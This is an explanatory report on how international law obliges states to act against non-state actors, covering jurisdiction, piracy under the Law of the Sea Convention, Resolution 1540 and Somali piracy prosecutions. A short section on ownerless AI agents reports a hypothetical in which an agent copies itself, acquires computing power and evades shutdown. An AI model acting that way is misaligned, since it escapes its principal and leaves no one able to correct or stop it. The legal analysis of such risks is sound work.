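# Obliging states to police non-state actors: piracy law, universal jurisdiction, UN Resolution 1540 and AI agents without owners

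## How international law reaches people who are not parties to it

International law is the rules that states have made, by agreement and long practice, to govern their dealings with one another. Its duties fall mainly on states, but much cross-border harm comes from pirates, traffickers, terrorist groups and companies. Lawyers call these non-state actors, meaning persons, groups or companies that do not act under the lawful authority of any state. International law deals with them mostly indirectly, by setting out what states may, and sometimes must, do about them. It relies on each state's own statutes, courts and police for the rest.

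International law usually reaches people indirectly because of how treaties work. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent, and the state must accept any duty in writing. The Convention's rules on outsiders cover only states, so a smuggler can neither join nor decline a treaty against smuggling. Some international rules do bind individuals directly, and tribunals have convicted people of genocide and war crimes under them, but these tribunals still depend on states to make the arrests. A computer program is even further from international law's direct reach. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents built to keep themselves running, points out that legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an actor in its own right.

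### Making law, trying cases, making arrests

Jurisdiction, the legal term for a state's power over people and events, comes in three kinds. A state uses prescriptive jurisdiction when it makes rules for conduct, adjudicative jurisdiction when its courts hear a case, and enforcement jurisdiction when its officers arrest, search or seize. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, counts all three among the powers a state may have beyond its borders, but the conditions differ a good deal. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, noted that a state with no right to make a law has no right to enforce it. But a state may have the right to outlaw an act and still have no right to go and arrest the person who did it.

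The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, made this distinction in 1927. A French steamer, the Lotus, had collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected. The Court sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not use its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it, but may, within its own territory, apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless a rule forbids it.

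Ryngaert recounts in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (2015) that opinion since the 1930s has moved from the permissive half of that ruling towards the opposite presumption, so that a state legislating for conduct abroad now needs a recognised ground. The ban on enforcement abroad still stands. Israeli agents broke this ban when they kidnapped the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, without Argentina's consent, and took him to Israel for trial. Lawyers have not settled whether the ban covers police officers who search a foreign server from their own country. Belgian law lets an investigating judge order the copying of data held abroad so long as the authorities inform the other state, and Ryngaert finds this hard to reconcile with the Lotus ruling.

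The *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the American Society of International Law's manual for judges, lists five recognised grounds for jurisdiction.

- **Territory.** A state may legislate for what happens within its borders, and also for conduct that begins abroad and takes effect at home.
- **Nationality.** It may regulate its own citizens, companies and ships wherever they are.
- **Nationality of the victim.** Lawyers call this passive personality. States once resisted it and now mostly tolerate it for certain offences, such as terrorism.
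- **Protection of the state.** This covers foreigners who threaten a state's basic interests from abroad, for example by counterfeiting its currency. The International Law Commission thought it might prove particularly relevant to new types of cybercrime.
- **Universal jurisdiction.** A state may try certain crimes with which it has no link of territory, nationality or victim, because of their gravity.

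These grounds overlap online. If a fraudster in one country uses a server in a second to empty bank accounts in a third, all three countries can claim that part of the crime took place on their territory. A fourth can claim jurisdiction if the fraudster is its national. National statutes add further claims. The American computer fraud law, for example, covers a machine outside the United States if its use affects American commerce. Ryngaert finds no rule of international law that ranks such claims. But only the country where the fraudster is located can send officers to make an arrest, so several states may have the power to make the law and try the case while the one state able to make the arrest does nothing.

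### From permission to duty

All five grounds are permissions, so a state that may prosecute a foreigner breaks no rule of jurisdiction by choosing not to. Ryngaert describes a newer strand of the law under which states must sometimes use their jurisdiction. Treaties on torture and terrorism, for instance, require a state to give its courts power over the crime if it finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite them.

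A treaty is the clearest source of such a duty. It binds only the states that join it, so the parties know what they have accepted, but a government content to shelter traffickers can stay out. Custom, the law that grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, also binds states that never signed anything. A treaty rule can become custom and so bind outsiders, as Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* recognises. However, custom usually takes a long time to form and tends to be vague about what exactly a state has to do.

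The third source is the UN Security Council. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can pass a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that binds all member states without their consent. A Chapter VII resolution can create a duty in a day, provided that none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The most important example for non-state actors is *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which orders every state to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to such actors. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the Council could lay down these binding rules because it had called proliferation a threat to international peace and security. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, locates the binding duties in the first three paragraphs, where the Council wrote "all States shall", and treats the rest as political commitments.

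*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing international law already obliges states to regulate private AI developers. It bases this duty on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific doubt is no excuse for inaction where the possible harm is grave. The duty falls on states because human rights law binds them and leaves them to regulate the developers. The paper treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, but concedes that lawyers still dispute its exact scope. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, governments would have a broad aim but little guidance on what to enact.

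### A state's own acts and its failure to stop others

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, adopted in 2001, hold a state responsible when conduct that international law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations. That conduct can be an omission. The acts of central and local state organs are always attributed to the state, even when officials exceed their instructions. The acts of private people are attributed to it only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when they follow the state's instructions, work under its direction or control, or do something the state later adopts as its own.

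A state's control over a non-state force is hard to prove. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that the International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, required "effective control". Financing, organising and equipping a force, and even selecting its targets, were not enough. The same paper finds the case of a state's own AI systems simple, because the acts of an autonomous weapon fielded by an army are acts of the state, regardless of what carried out the individual action.

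Otherwise, private conduct is not attributed to the state. International law could in theory hold a state responsible for everything its nationals do, but the International Law Commission explains that the law avoids this partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A state is still responsible for its own neglect. In 1923 attackers on Greek soil killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and several members of the commission he chaired, which was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations asked a committee of jurists about Greece's responsibility, and they replied that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch and try the culprits. Similarly, when a crowd storms an embassy, the crowd's acts are not attributed to the host state, but the state is responsible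 if it failed to protect the building or made no proper effort to retake it.

Under Article 14 of the same text, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government that neglects its harbours for ten years has not breached the duty if, by luck, the event never happens.

### Five mechanisms

The table ranks the main legal mechanisms by how much they demand of a state, from a power it may choose to use to a continuing obligation to pass laws.

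| Mechanism | Which states | Trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May seize | Every state has the power; none has to use it | A pirate ship on the high seas | Custom, restated in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
| May try (universal jurisdiction) | Every state has the power; none has to use it | A crime of sufficient gravity under international law, wherever it happened; in practice the suspect is usually in the country | Mostly custom |
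| Must try or hand over (duty to extradite or prosecute) | The parties to the treaty in question | The presence of a suspect on the state's territory | Treaty |
| Must prevent harm from its territory (due diligence) | Every state | Activity on its territory that threatens serious harm to another state, and that officials know of or ought to know of | Mostly custom |
| Must legislate and control | Every UN member state | No incident needed: the duty runs from the Council's decision | Chapter VII resolution |

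Seizing a ship is an act of enforcement, and on the high seas normally only the flag state, where the ship is registered, may do it. Piracy is an old exception, and the only entry in the table that lets a state's officers make arrests outside their own territory. Universal jurisdiction expands which cases a state's courts can hear but not where its police can make arrests, so a state that wants to try a foreigner for torture has to wait for the suspect to arrive or ask another government to extradite them.

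Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory, so a government that made a proper effort and failed has still complied. The duty to legislate is stricter in this respect, because a missing statute is itself a breach, even if no one has ever tried to build a bomb in the country. But a more demanding rule does not reliably achieve more. For example, a navy that wants to catch pirates may do more when it is merely permitted to act than a reluctant ministry does under a binding order.

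### An AI agent that nobody answers for

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses artificial intelligence to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, including any copies an agent makes of itself. Such an agent ordinarily has a principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts and who answers for what it does. An ownerless AI agent is one that keeps acting although no person or organisation controls it or answers for it. It may have lost its principal, or someone may have set it up without one.

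Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe one way this could happen. An agent gains the ability to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and its copies keep running without any principal's authorisation. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes another possible way, in which the owner of an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet dies or loses the keys. The agent keeps working, with its costs paid from the wallet, and nothing on the blockchain records the change.

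Reid and colleagues hold that the acts of a runaway population of agents remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed it, and any court that can find that organisation can pursue it. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that tracing a harm back to a human author becomes steadily harder as an agent produces offspring and modifies itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers treating an AI system as property with an owner, or as a ward with a guardian, and concludes that both models fail when there is no identifiable human sponsor.

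That paper favours a default legal status for the agent itself, so that courts have something to sanction. The obvious danger, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* raises, is that people would use the new legal person as a shield for harm they had arranged. Blycha and colleagues leave the question of personhood open, and their proposed registry would exclude any agent without an identified owner. Registered businesses would then refuse to deal with such an agent, but it could still operate everywhere else.

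Personhood in national law would not settle what states owe one another, and attribution offers little help with that question. The 2001 articles cover organs, entities, persons and groups of persons, and the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has held that attributing an act to a state requires identifying the actors and their association with the state with reasonable certainty. An ownerless agent has no such association. A claim that a state failed to prevent harm avoids this obstacle, because the omission is the state's own and the claim depends on what its officials knew and could have done. But it still requires a state whose territory or computers the agent was using. It remains unclear which of the five mechanisms, if any, could cover an ownerless AI agent, since there is no ship to board and no suspect to hand over.

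## Piracy: who counts as a pirate and what any state may do

The modern rules on seizing and trying pirates are in Articles 100 to 107 and 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States adopted the convention in 1982 and took its piracy articles almost unchanged from a 1958 convention. Zolyniak (2024), in *What Makes a Pirate?*, counts 169 parties. The United States is not a party but largely follows the text as a statement of customary international law. Most lawyers agree that the piracy articles are customary law and so bind non-parties too.

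### The definition in Article 101

Under Article 101, the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit piracy when they carry out an illegal act of violence or detention, or any act of depredation (plunder), for private ends. The target must be another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or be in a place outside any state's jurisdiction. An attack that fails any of these conditions is not piracy, however brutal.

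Attackers can be guilty of piracy without stealing anything. In 1934 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, held in a case from Hong Kong that a failed attempt at robbery was piracy. American law was slower to change because the Supreme Court had defined piracy in 1820 as robbery at sea. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the piracy convictions of Somalis who had only fired at a ship, the USS Nicholas. It made no difference that the ship was a warship. *Piracy* (Shearer, 2010) explains that only the attacking ship has to be private.

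The article does not specify whose law determines whether an act is "illegal". Kritsiotis (2011), in *The Contingencies of Piracy*, reports the criticism that the definition would be more coherent without the word. Some leading scholars leave that question to the courts of the state that makes the seizure.

Because the definition of piracy requires a second ship, it excludes people who take over a vessel they are already aboard. The Privy Council observed that nobody would call a passenger on a liner a pirate for robbing another passenger. The same rule excluded the Palestinian gunmen who boarded the Italian cruise ship Achille Lauro as passengers in 1985, seized it and killed an American. Italy convicted them of terrorism offences. States then negotiated the 1988 convention on the safety of shipping, which requires neither a second ship nor private ends but binds only its parties.

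Under Article 102, if the crew of a warship mutinies and takes control, the vessel counts as a private ship, so its attacks on other ships can be piracy. Article 103 defines a pirate ship by how the people in dominant control intend to use it, so a navy need not wait for the first attack.

Article 101 also covers people who knowingly take part in running a pirate ship, and people who incite or intentionally help pirates. The Institute of International Law's *Piracy, Present Problems* (2023), a resolution by a private association of scholars, holds that these helpers need not be at sea. An American appeals court reached the same conclusion about people who aid pirates. Zolyniak objects that this fits badly with a treaty that divides the sea into zones and gives states different powers in each.

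Where piracy can happen depends on those zones. A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The exclusive economic zone lies beyond that, out to 200 nautical miles. There the coastal state controls fishing and other resources but has no general power to police crime. Article 58(2) applies the high-seas rules on piracy in this zone too. Without it, piracy law would not cover most of the waters where pirates attack. According to the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an arbitral tribunal confirmed in 2020 that the rules apply there, in the Enrica Lexie case between Italy and India. The same attack inside the territorial sea is "armed robbery at sea", and only the coastal state may deal with it. When the drafters in the 1950s referred to places outside any state's jurisdiction, they had in mind unclaimed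 islands and the shores of unoccupied territory.

### Two readings of "private ends"

The Convention does not define "private ends". Shearer reads the phrase as a test of motive, so an attack for money qualifies and an attack for a political cause does not. On the rival reading, violence serves private ends whenever no state has authorised it, whatever the attackers' motive.

Some historical evidence supports the rival reading. For centuries governments issued commissions to private captains, called privateers, to capture enemy merchant ships. A privateer did much the same things as a pirate, but his commission protected him from being hanged for them. European powers abolished the practice by treaty in 1856. In 1885 a federal court in New York held in the Ambrose Light case that a ship sent out by rebels was technically piratical because no government had recognised them as belligerents.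 The rebels' political aims did not change the result.

Other authorities disagree. In 1837 British forces in Canada destroyed the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels, and Britain defended the attack by calling the ship piratical. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that calling people pirates for joining a civil war meant abandoning the ordinary meaning of the word.

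Modern courts have mostly faced the question in cases about protesters. Belgium's highest court held in 1986 that Greenpeace activists had committed piracy when they attacked a Dutch ship they accused of polluting, because they acted "in support of a personal point of view". An American appeals court relied on that judgment when it found that Sea Shepherd, an anti-whaling group, had acted for private ends in ramming a Japanese whaling vessel and throwing acid at it. Both rulings extend "private ends" well beyond greed, but they do so by treating a moral cause as personal. They don't settle how a court would treat an armed movement that governs territory.

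### Boarding, seizure and trial

Under Article 110 of the Convention, a warship may stop and board a foreign ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owners are due compensation for any loss.

Article 105 allows any state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people aboard and take the property. The seizing state's courts may decide the penalties and what happens to the ship, subject to the rights of innocent third parties. The state needs no link of nationality or territory to the case. Under Article 106, a state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds is liable to the ship's flag state for the damage.

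Article 107 limits seizures for piracy to warships, military aircraft and other clearly marked government craft authorized to make them. A shipping company cannot send out its own pirate hunters. But the Institute of International Law accepts that people on a ship under attack may detain their attackers until they can hand them over to a warship.

The law is less clear on which states may hold the trial. Judge John Bassett Moore of the Permanent Court of International Justice wrote in 1927 that any nation could try a pirate who came into its jurisdiction, but Article 105 mentions only the state that made the seizure. Navies have often handed suspects to a third country for trial, under agreements that the Security Council has endorsed.

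Prosecuting pirates also depends on national law, because international law has no means of its own for trying or punishing them, as the Privy Council observed in 1934. The US Congress made piracy a crime in 1790, but the Supreme Court ruled that the statute covered only offences against the United States. American courts could not exercise universal jurisdiction over piracy until Congress passed a new law in 1819, even though international law already allowed it. According to the International Law Commission's research, more than a hundred national statutes now deal with piracy or armed robbery at sea, but AALCO notes that they are not uniform, even among parties to the Convention.

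### Ships without nationality

Article 110 also lets a warship board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. A ship that has never registered with a flag state, or that switches between two flags for convenience, has no state entitled to object on its behalf. This makes it the closest parallel in the law of the sea to an AI agent without a principal.

Courts and scholars disagree about what the boarding party may do next. American courts have held since the early 1980s, mainly in drug-smuggling cases, that any state may apply its criminal law to a stateless ship. On this view, only the flag state's right limits jurisdiction on the high seas, and a stateless ship has no flag state. Churchill and Lowe, in their textbook *The Law of the Sea*, prefer the view that the prosecuting state still needs some link with the ship or the crime. The sailors on a stateless ship are still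 nationals of some country, and their own governments may object to the trial.

The Convention's text supports Churchill and Lowe's view. Article 105 provides for the seizure, arrest and trial of pirates, but for stateless ships the Convention provides only a right to board. Having no nationality is also not a crime in itself, so a prosecutor has to find some other offence, and piracy is the only one that the Convention expressly allows every state's courts to try without any link to the case. The United States nevertheless has a long-standing practice of trying smugglers whom its Coast Guard catches on unregistered boats.

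### Enemies of all mankind

Cicero called pirates the enemies of all peoples, and later lawyers turned this into the Latin phrase *hostis humani generis*, enemy of mankind. Alcaide Fernández (2012), in *Hostes humani generis*, points out that the phrase appears in no treaty. Writers who used it generally meant that pirates deserved punishment and that any state could try them.

Judge Moore gave the legal reason in his dissent in the Lotus case. He wrote that pirates operate on the open sea, where no nation has a right or a duty to keep order. A robber on land is always in the territory of some state that has the power and the motive to catch him. At sea, only the flag state could normally act, and a pirate's flag might be false or his flag state far away. The law therefore denied him the protection of any flag he carried and let every nation capture and punish him in the interest of all.

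Under Article 104 of the Convention, a pirate ship may keep its nationality, and whether it does depends on the law of the flag state. Older writers went further and held that a pirate lost his nationality altogether, a theory the Convention does not adopt.

The modern rules on piracy depend much more on where a crime happens than on how terrible it is. A robbery 11 miles from the coast can be just as cruel as one 13 miles out, but only the more distant one is piracy. This fits the ordinary explanation for letting any state act against pirates, that somebody has to be able to act where no state is in charge. It fits less well with the famous phrase "enemies of all mankind", which suggests that pirates are subject to every state because their crimes are so terrible. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel took that view in 1758, and he put professional poisoners, assassins and arsonists in the same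 class.

Governments have repeatedly tried to extend the piracy rules to other wrongs, with modest results. Britain and the United States wanted to equate the slave trade with piracy, but other states did not simply accept the comparison, and permitting searches of suspected slave ships had taken more than fifty bilateral agreements by 1882. A 1922 treaty would have punished those who attacked merchant ships in breach of the laws of war, including submarine crews, "as if for an act of piracy", but it never came into force. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, several states declared at Nyon that submarine attacks on neutral merchant ships should count as piracy, though Shearer finds it hard to see any legal justification for this. Calling something piracy has seldom created new powers without states' agreement.

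### How much Article 100 demands

Moore wrote that no nation had a duty to police the high seas. Article 100 now requires all states to "co-operate to the fullest possible extent" in repressing piracy, but lawyers disagree about how much of a duty this creates.

On a narrow reading, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does little to oblige states to punish pirates. Article 105 provides that a state "may" seize a pirate ship and that its courts "may" decide on the penalties, so a navy that releases captured pirates breaks no express rule. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report* (2026) recalls the International Law Commission's earlier acknowledgement that the Convention permits states to make piracy a crime but does not require it. Zolyniak likewise describes prosecution as discretionary.

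Others find a real duty to act, as the Commission did in its 1956 commentary on the draft from which Article 100 comes. The Commission wrote that a state would be failing in a legal duty if it had an opportunity to take measures against piracy and neglected to do so, although it must have some latitude over the means. Kritsiotis cites later scholars who speak of a duty on every state to act against piracy, or of a "strong duty of cooperation".

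The Institute of International Law has gone furthest in interpreting piracy law as imposing duties on states. In its 2023 resolution, it reads Article 100 as requiring states to pass piracy laws and, as far as is reasonable and practicable, to take urgent action at sea. It also interprets the permission in Article 105 in light of the duty in Article 100, and concludes that a state that has detained a suspect must submit the case to its own prosecuting authorities or transfer the person to another state for that purpose. This would bring piracy law close to the terrorism treaties, which require states to extradite or prosecute suspects.

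Kritsiotis is more doubtful about the strength of the obligation, "such as it is". Its qualification, "to the fullest possible extent", does not appear in Article 99, which requires states to take effective measures against the transport of slaves. But he concedes the comparison may be unfair, since Article 99 concerns a state's own ships, over which it already has full control.

The Institute's resolution is the opinion of eminent scholars, but it does not bind anyone. The resolution's duty to submit a case for prosecution is hard to reconcile with a treaty that uses "may" for both seizure and trial. A state that refused all help, for example by sheltering pirates in its ports or ignoring every request for evidence, would probably breach Article 100 on any reading. A state that kept its navy at home, or caught pirates and let them go, would be much harder to hold to account.

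### The Houthi attacks in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023 to show support for Hamas. On 19 November they landed fighters by helicopter on the cargo ship Galaxy Leader and seized it, apparently after small fast boats had intercepted it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Houthi Attacks on Merchant Vessels in the Red Sea*. Other attacks used missiles and drones. Nghien Cuu Bien Dong's *The 2023-2025 Red Sea Crisis and Implications for the Indo-Pacific* gives an estimate of more than 300 attacks on commercial vessels by May 2025. In February 2024 the US State Department condemned the missile and drone attacks as piracy, but Zolyniak notes that the department did not make clear which definition it was using.

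Much of the campaign falls outside the definition of piracy, whatever its motive. A missile crew on land is not the crew of a ship or aircraft, as the definition requires. Many of the attacks also took place in the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, which is narrow enough to lie within the coastal states' territorial waters, where an attack cannot be piracy. Drone attacks are a less clear case, because a drone may count as an aircraft even without a crew on board.

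The seizure of the Galaxy Leader comes much closer to piracy, because the attackers came from other craft and detained a ship and its crew. If it took place outside territorial waters, whether it was piracy depends on whether the Houthis were acting privately. Under the motive test they were not, since they wanted to influence a war. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore concludes for this reason that the attacks are not piracy, but acknowledges that some scholars disagree.

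The other test, whether a state authorised the violence, gives no clear answer for the Houthis. Under the reasoning in the Ambrose Light case, fighters whom no government recognises are pirates. But a commentator in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, argues that the Houthis are the de facto authority in much of Yemen and so are closer to a state than to private actors. The Institute of International Law's resolution excludes acts of a state from piracy but does not address groups in between. "Private ends" therefore probably excludes the Houthis, though this is not settled.

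Papastavridis, writing for the Greek policy institute ELIAMEP, thinks no single label fits the whole campaign. Depending on the means and the target, an attack could be piracy, an act in the armed conflict with the Houthis, or an offence under the 1988 convention on the safety of shipping. The label matters because only piracy would let any state, however remote from the conflict, seize a Houthi boat and try its crew. If an attack is not piracy, a state can still protect ships flying its own flag, and states fighting the Houthis can rely on the law of armed conflict.

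### The International Law Commission's draft articles

The Commission, which drafted the 1956 text behind today's rules, is working on piracy again. In 2023 it provisionally adopted a definition that repeats Article 101 word for word, and noted that Article 58(2) extends it to exclusive economic zones. The special rapporteur, the member in charge of the topic, had wanted to add any act that national or international law defines as piracy. Paparinskis (2023), in *Prevention and repression of piracy and armed robbery at sea*, reports that the drafting committee rejected this addition because criminal law must be clear about what it forbids. The committee left the meaning of "private ends" to the commentary.

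The rapporteur resigned in 2024, and his successor, Louis Savadogo, proposed ten new draft articles in February 2026. By July the drafting committee had adopted six provisions based on some of them. *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea* (Fife, 2026), the chair's statement of 17 July, sets out the texts. One provides that autonomous or remotely operated craft may commit piracy or be its victims, and the committee understood "autonomous" to include craft controlled by artificial intelligence. Another would require each state to make piracy a crime, including attempts and conspiracy, and a third would require each state to establish jurisdiction over it.

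The committee wanted states to be obliged to establish jurisdiction but not to exercise it, so it did not adopt the Institute's rule that states must submit every detained suspect's case for prosecution. The draft also keeps the word "may" for seizure and penalties, although it now recognises trials by states that receive suspects under transfer agreements. A duty to legislate would still go beyond the Convention. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, said in May that the rapporteur's report did not yet fully explain the legal basis for the article on criminalisation. He also questioned a proposal to oblige states to confiscate pirates' assets. Article 105 leaves confiscation to their discretion, and the committee has not yet adopted the proposal.

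The July texts remain provisional. Fife presented them for information only, and the Commission has not completed its first reading of the articles. The General Assembly recommended that its legal committee begin debating the Commission's annual report on 26 October 2026. Even the finished articles would not bind anyone unless states turned them into a treaty or came to accept them as customary law.

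## How often states have tried pirates

Any state that captures pirates on the high seas may try them, but before 2008 hardly any did so for attacks on other countries' ships. Somali gangs then began seizing merchant vessels in large numbers, and about twenty countries sent warships to stop them. The navies soon caught hundreds of suspects, and their governments had to decide whether to try them.

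### Attacks and prosecutions from 1998 to 2009

In 2010, the American lawyers Eugene Kontorovich and Steven Art published a systematic count to find what share of pirate attacks led to a prosecution under universal jurisdiction. Nobody can calculate this share for torture or war crimes, because so many go unrecorded. Attacks at sea are better documented, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has published regular reports of them since 1995.

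Kontorovich and Art counted attacks using the IMO's reports, leaving out those in territorial waters, which are not piracy. To find prosecutions, they read the monthly reports, which describe how the authorities responded to each attack, and searched news coverage and the records of American naval intelligence and the International Maritime Bureau, the shipping industry's monitoring body. They counted a case once a state had begun criminal proceedings, whether or not it won a conviction, and treated a gang's trial for one attack as one prosecution. They excluded trials by the flag state of the ship attacked, or by any other state relying on an ordinary ground of jurisdiction.

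| Period | Attacks in international waters | Prosecutions under universal jurisdiction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 754 | 4 | 0.53% |
| 2008–2009 | 404 | 13 | 3.22% |
| Whole period | 1,158 | 17 | 1.47% |

Kenya brought thirteen of the seventeen prosecutions, China two, and India and Yemen one each. No Western state brought any. India's case shows how such trials can fail. In 1999 its navy caught the Indonesian hijackers of the Alondra Rainbow, a Japanese-owned ship registered in Panama. A court in Mumbai sentenced fifteen men to seven years each in 2003, but an appeal court acquitted them all in 2005, after the ship's Japanese captain had refused to identify them.

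The true share is probably lower, because shipping companies often don't report failed attacks, to avoid delays and higher insurance premiums. But the count misses any trial that began after early 2010. It also provides little information about trials by states with a direct link to the attack, which could in principle have made universal jurisdiction unnecessary. Such trials seem unlikely to have done so, since the IMO's reports mention a local investigation in fewer than 150 of the 1,158 attacks. For comparison, American police clear about 27% of robberies, although a case can be cleared without a trial, once police arrest a suspect and refer them for prosecution.

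### Counting suspects instead of attacks

Jack Lang, a former French minister who advised the UN Secretary-General on Somali piracy, reported in January 2011 that about a third of the suspects navies caught from 2008 to early 2010 faced prosecution. After the autumn of 2010, under a tenth did. Both shares are far higher than Kontorovich and Art's because Lang counted only people already in custody, and most pirates were never caught. His figures also weren't limited to prosecutions under universal jurisdiction.

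*Prosecuting Maritime Piracy*, by Scharf, Newton and Sterio, reports that 20 countries brought more than 1,000 Somali pirates to justice between 2008 and 2012. This is compatible with Lang's account, because a large number of defendants can still be a small share of the suspects captured. If one suspect in three went to trial, a thousand defendants would imply about three thousand captures. The total also includes people whom navies never held, because Somali authorities arrested and tried suspects themselves.

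The longest count is in Garrod (2019), *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, which records prosecutions of 1,248 suspects in 23 states over ten years from 2006. Thirteen states that sent warships tried 22% of them, and ten states in the region tried the other 78%. Somalia held 43% of the regional prosecutions, or roughly 420 suspects, a third of the worldwide total. Although it had almost no functioning government, Somalia therefore tried more suspects than those thirteen states combined, and it needed no special rule of jurisdiction to try its own citizens.

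These totals are not exact. In *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, Kontorovich (2019) counts only "over 400" people prosecuted in a decade, in at least fifteen countries. The difference may come from which trials each author included. The Somali trials are an obvious possibility, but leaving them out would not explain the whole difference.

### Why navies released suspects

When a warship stopped a suspicious boat, it usually destroyed the weapons and ladders on board and let the crew go. Sailors called this "catch and release". According to a British press report, the Royal Navy captured 66 suspects in 2009 and freed them all.

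Governments that chose not to try pirates most often cited cost. A trial in Hamburg or Rotterdam for an attack in the Gulf of Aden needs interpreters and witnesses from several countries, and no court can compel a foreign sailor to come and testify. After a conviction, the state has to pay for years of imprisonment. Evidence was another problem, since finding guns and a ladder on a boat is suspicious but does not prove that its crew attacked a particular ship. Some European governments also feared that pirates would ask for asylum, or would argue after serving their sentences that nobody could lawfully send them back to Somalia.

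States have released some suspects despite strong evidence. In December 2009 the Dutch navy held a group of suspected pirates whose victims had photographed them, which should have made prosecution unusually easy. The European Union could not find a country willing to take the case, and the Dutch let the men go. A senior Hamburg prosecutor had said that year that German courts "cannot, and should not, act as World Police", and that Germany would prosecute only where it had a particular interest.

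Many states also lacked the national laws needed to try foreigners for piracy, as the United States did until 1819. Kenya met this problem in its first Somali case, in 2006. An American destroyer had captured ten men who had hijacked an Indian ship, and the United States handed them to Kenya for trial. The defence argued that Kenya had never written the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea into its own law. The government wrongly replied that it had, but the magistrate relied on an old section of the penal code and sentenced each man to seven years. On appeal, the High Court went further and held that Kenya would have been bound to apply international norms even if it had not ratified the Convention. Parliament provided a clear legal basis only in September 2009, with a new shipping act that expressly covers foreigners who commit piracy outside Kenya.

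### Paying neighbours to hold the trials

The UN Security Council dealt first with the problem of reaching the pirates. Resolution 1816 of June 2008 authorised foreign navies to pursue them into Somali territorial waters, and Resolution 1851 that December extended the permission to operations on land. Somalia's weak transitional government had asked for help. The powers were temporary and the Council had to renew them, as it did again in Resolution 1950 of 2010 (United Nations, 2011).

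The Council did much less to supply courts. Resolution 1816 called on states to cooperate in deciding who should prosecute, but it did not order anyone to hold a trial. In early 2009, the United States and the European Union made agreements with Kenya that allowed their navies to transfer suspects to Kenyan courts. Similar arrangements with the Seychelles and Mauritius followed. In return, the sending states and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime paid for courtrooms, prisons, training for judges and better coast guards. A UN trust fund set up in January 2010 helped pay for prosecution and detention.

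The agreements led to trials at a rate never before reached under universal jurisdiction. By Kontorovich's count, Kenya tried 164 suspects in seventeen cases, the Seychelles 152 in thirteen, and Mauritius twelve in a single case. Some of the pirates tried in the Seychelles had fired on its coast guard, but most of the defendants in Kenya had no connection with the country until a foreign warship put them ashore there.

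The system worked only as long as the host country was satisfied with the deal. Kenya stopped accepting new suspects in late 2009, and in spring 2010 its foreign minister announced that it would take no more because its partners had not delivered the promised help. The attorney general complained that nobody had consulted him about the agreements and that Kenya was carrying more than its share. Kenya later softened its position in talks with donors. Its withdrawal pushed the United States and Germany to bring their own cases, but it is also consistent with the sharp fall in prosecutions that Lang found after that autumn.

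In April 2010 the Council responded with Resolution 1918, which acknowledged Kenya's difficulties, asked other states to share the burden and requested a study of alternatives, including an international piracy court. Governments never created such a court. Resolutions in 2011 and 2012 encouraged regional states to keep trying suspects on behalf of the navies that had caught them. The Council never made these trials compulsory, and money was the main incentive for states to hold them.

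### Who pays to punish crimes against others

Four years before the Somali wave, Kontorovich (2004) argued in *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction* that states would seldom use this power. He assumed that governments weigh the costs and benefits to themselves. States harmed by a crime can usually claim jurisdiction on ordinary grounds, so universal jurisdiction only adds permission for states that the crime did not harm, and these have the least reason to spend money on prosecuting it.

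A trial of this kind is what economists call a public good. One country bears the whole cost, while every country with ships in the area benefits from having fewer pirates at sea. Each government therefore does best if another one prosecutes, and may wait for it to do so, which economists call the free-rider problem. Allowing more states to prosecute does not help, because one trial is enough and each state has more reason to wait when there are more possible volunteers. This explains why two hundred states that are permitted to prosecute may hold fewer trials than one state that is required to.

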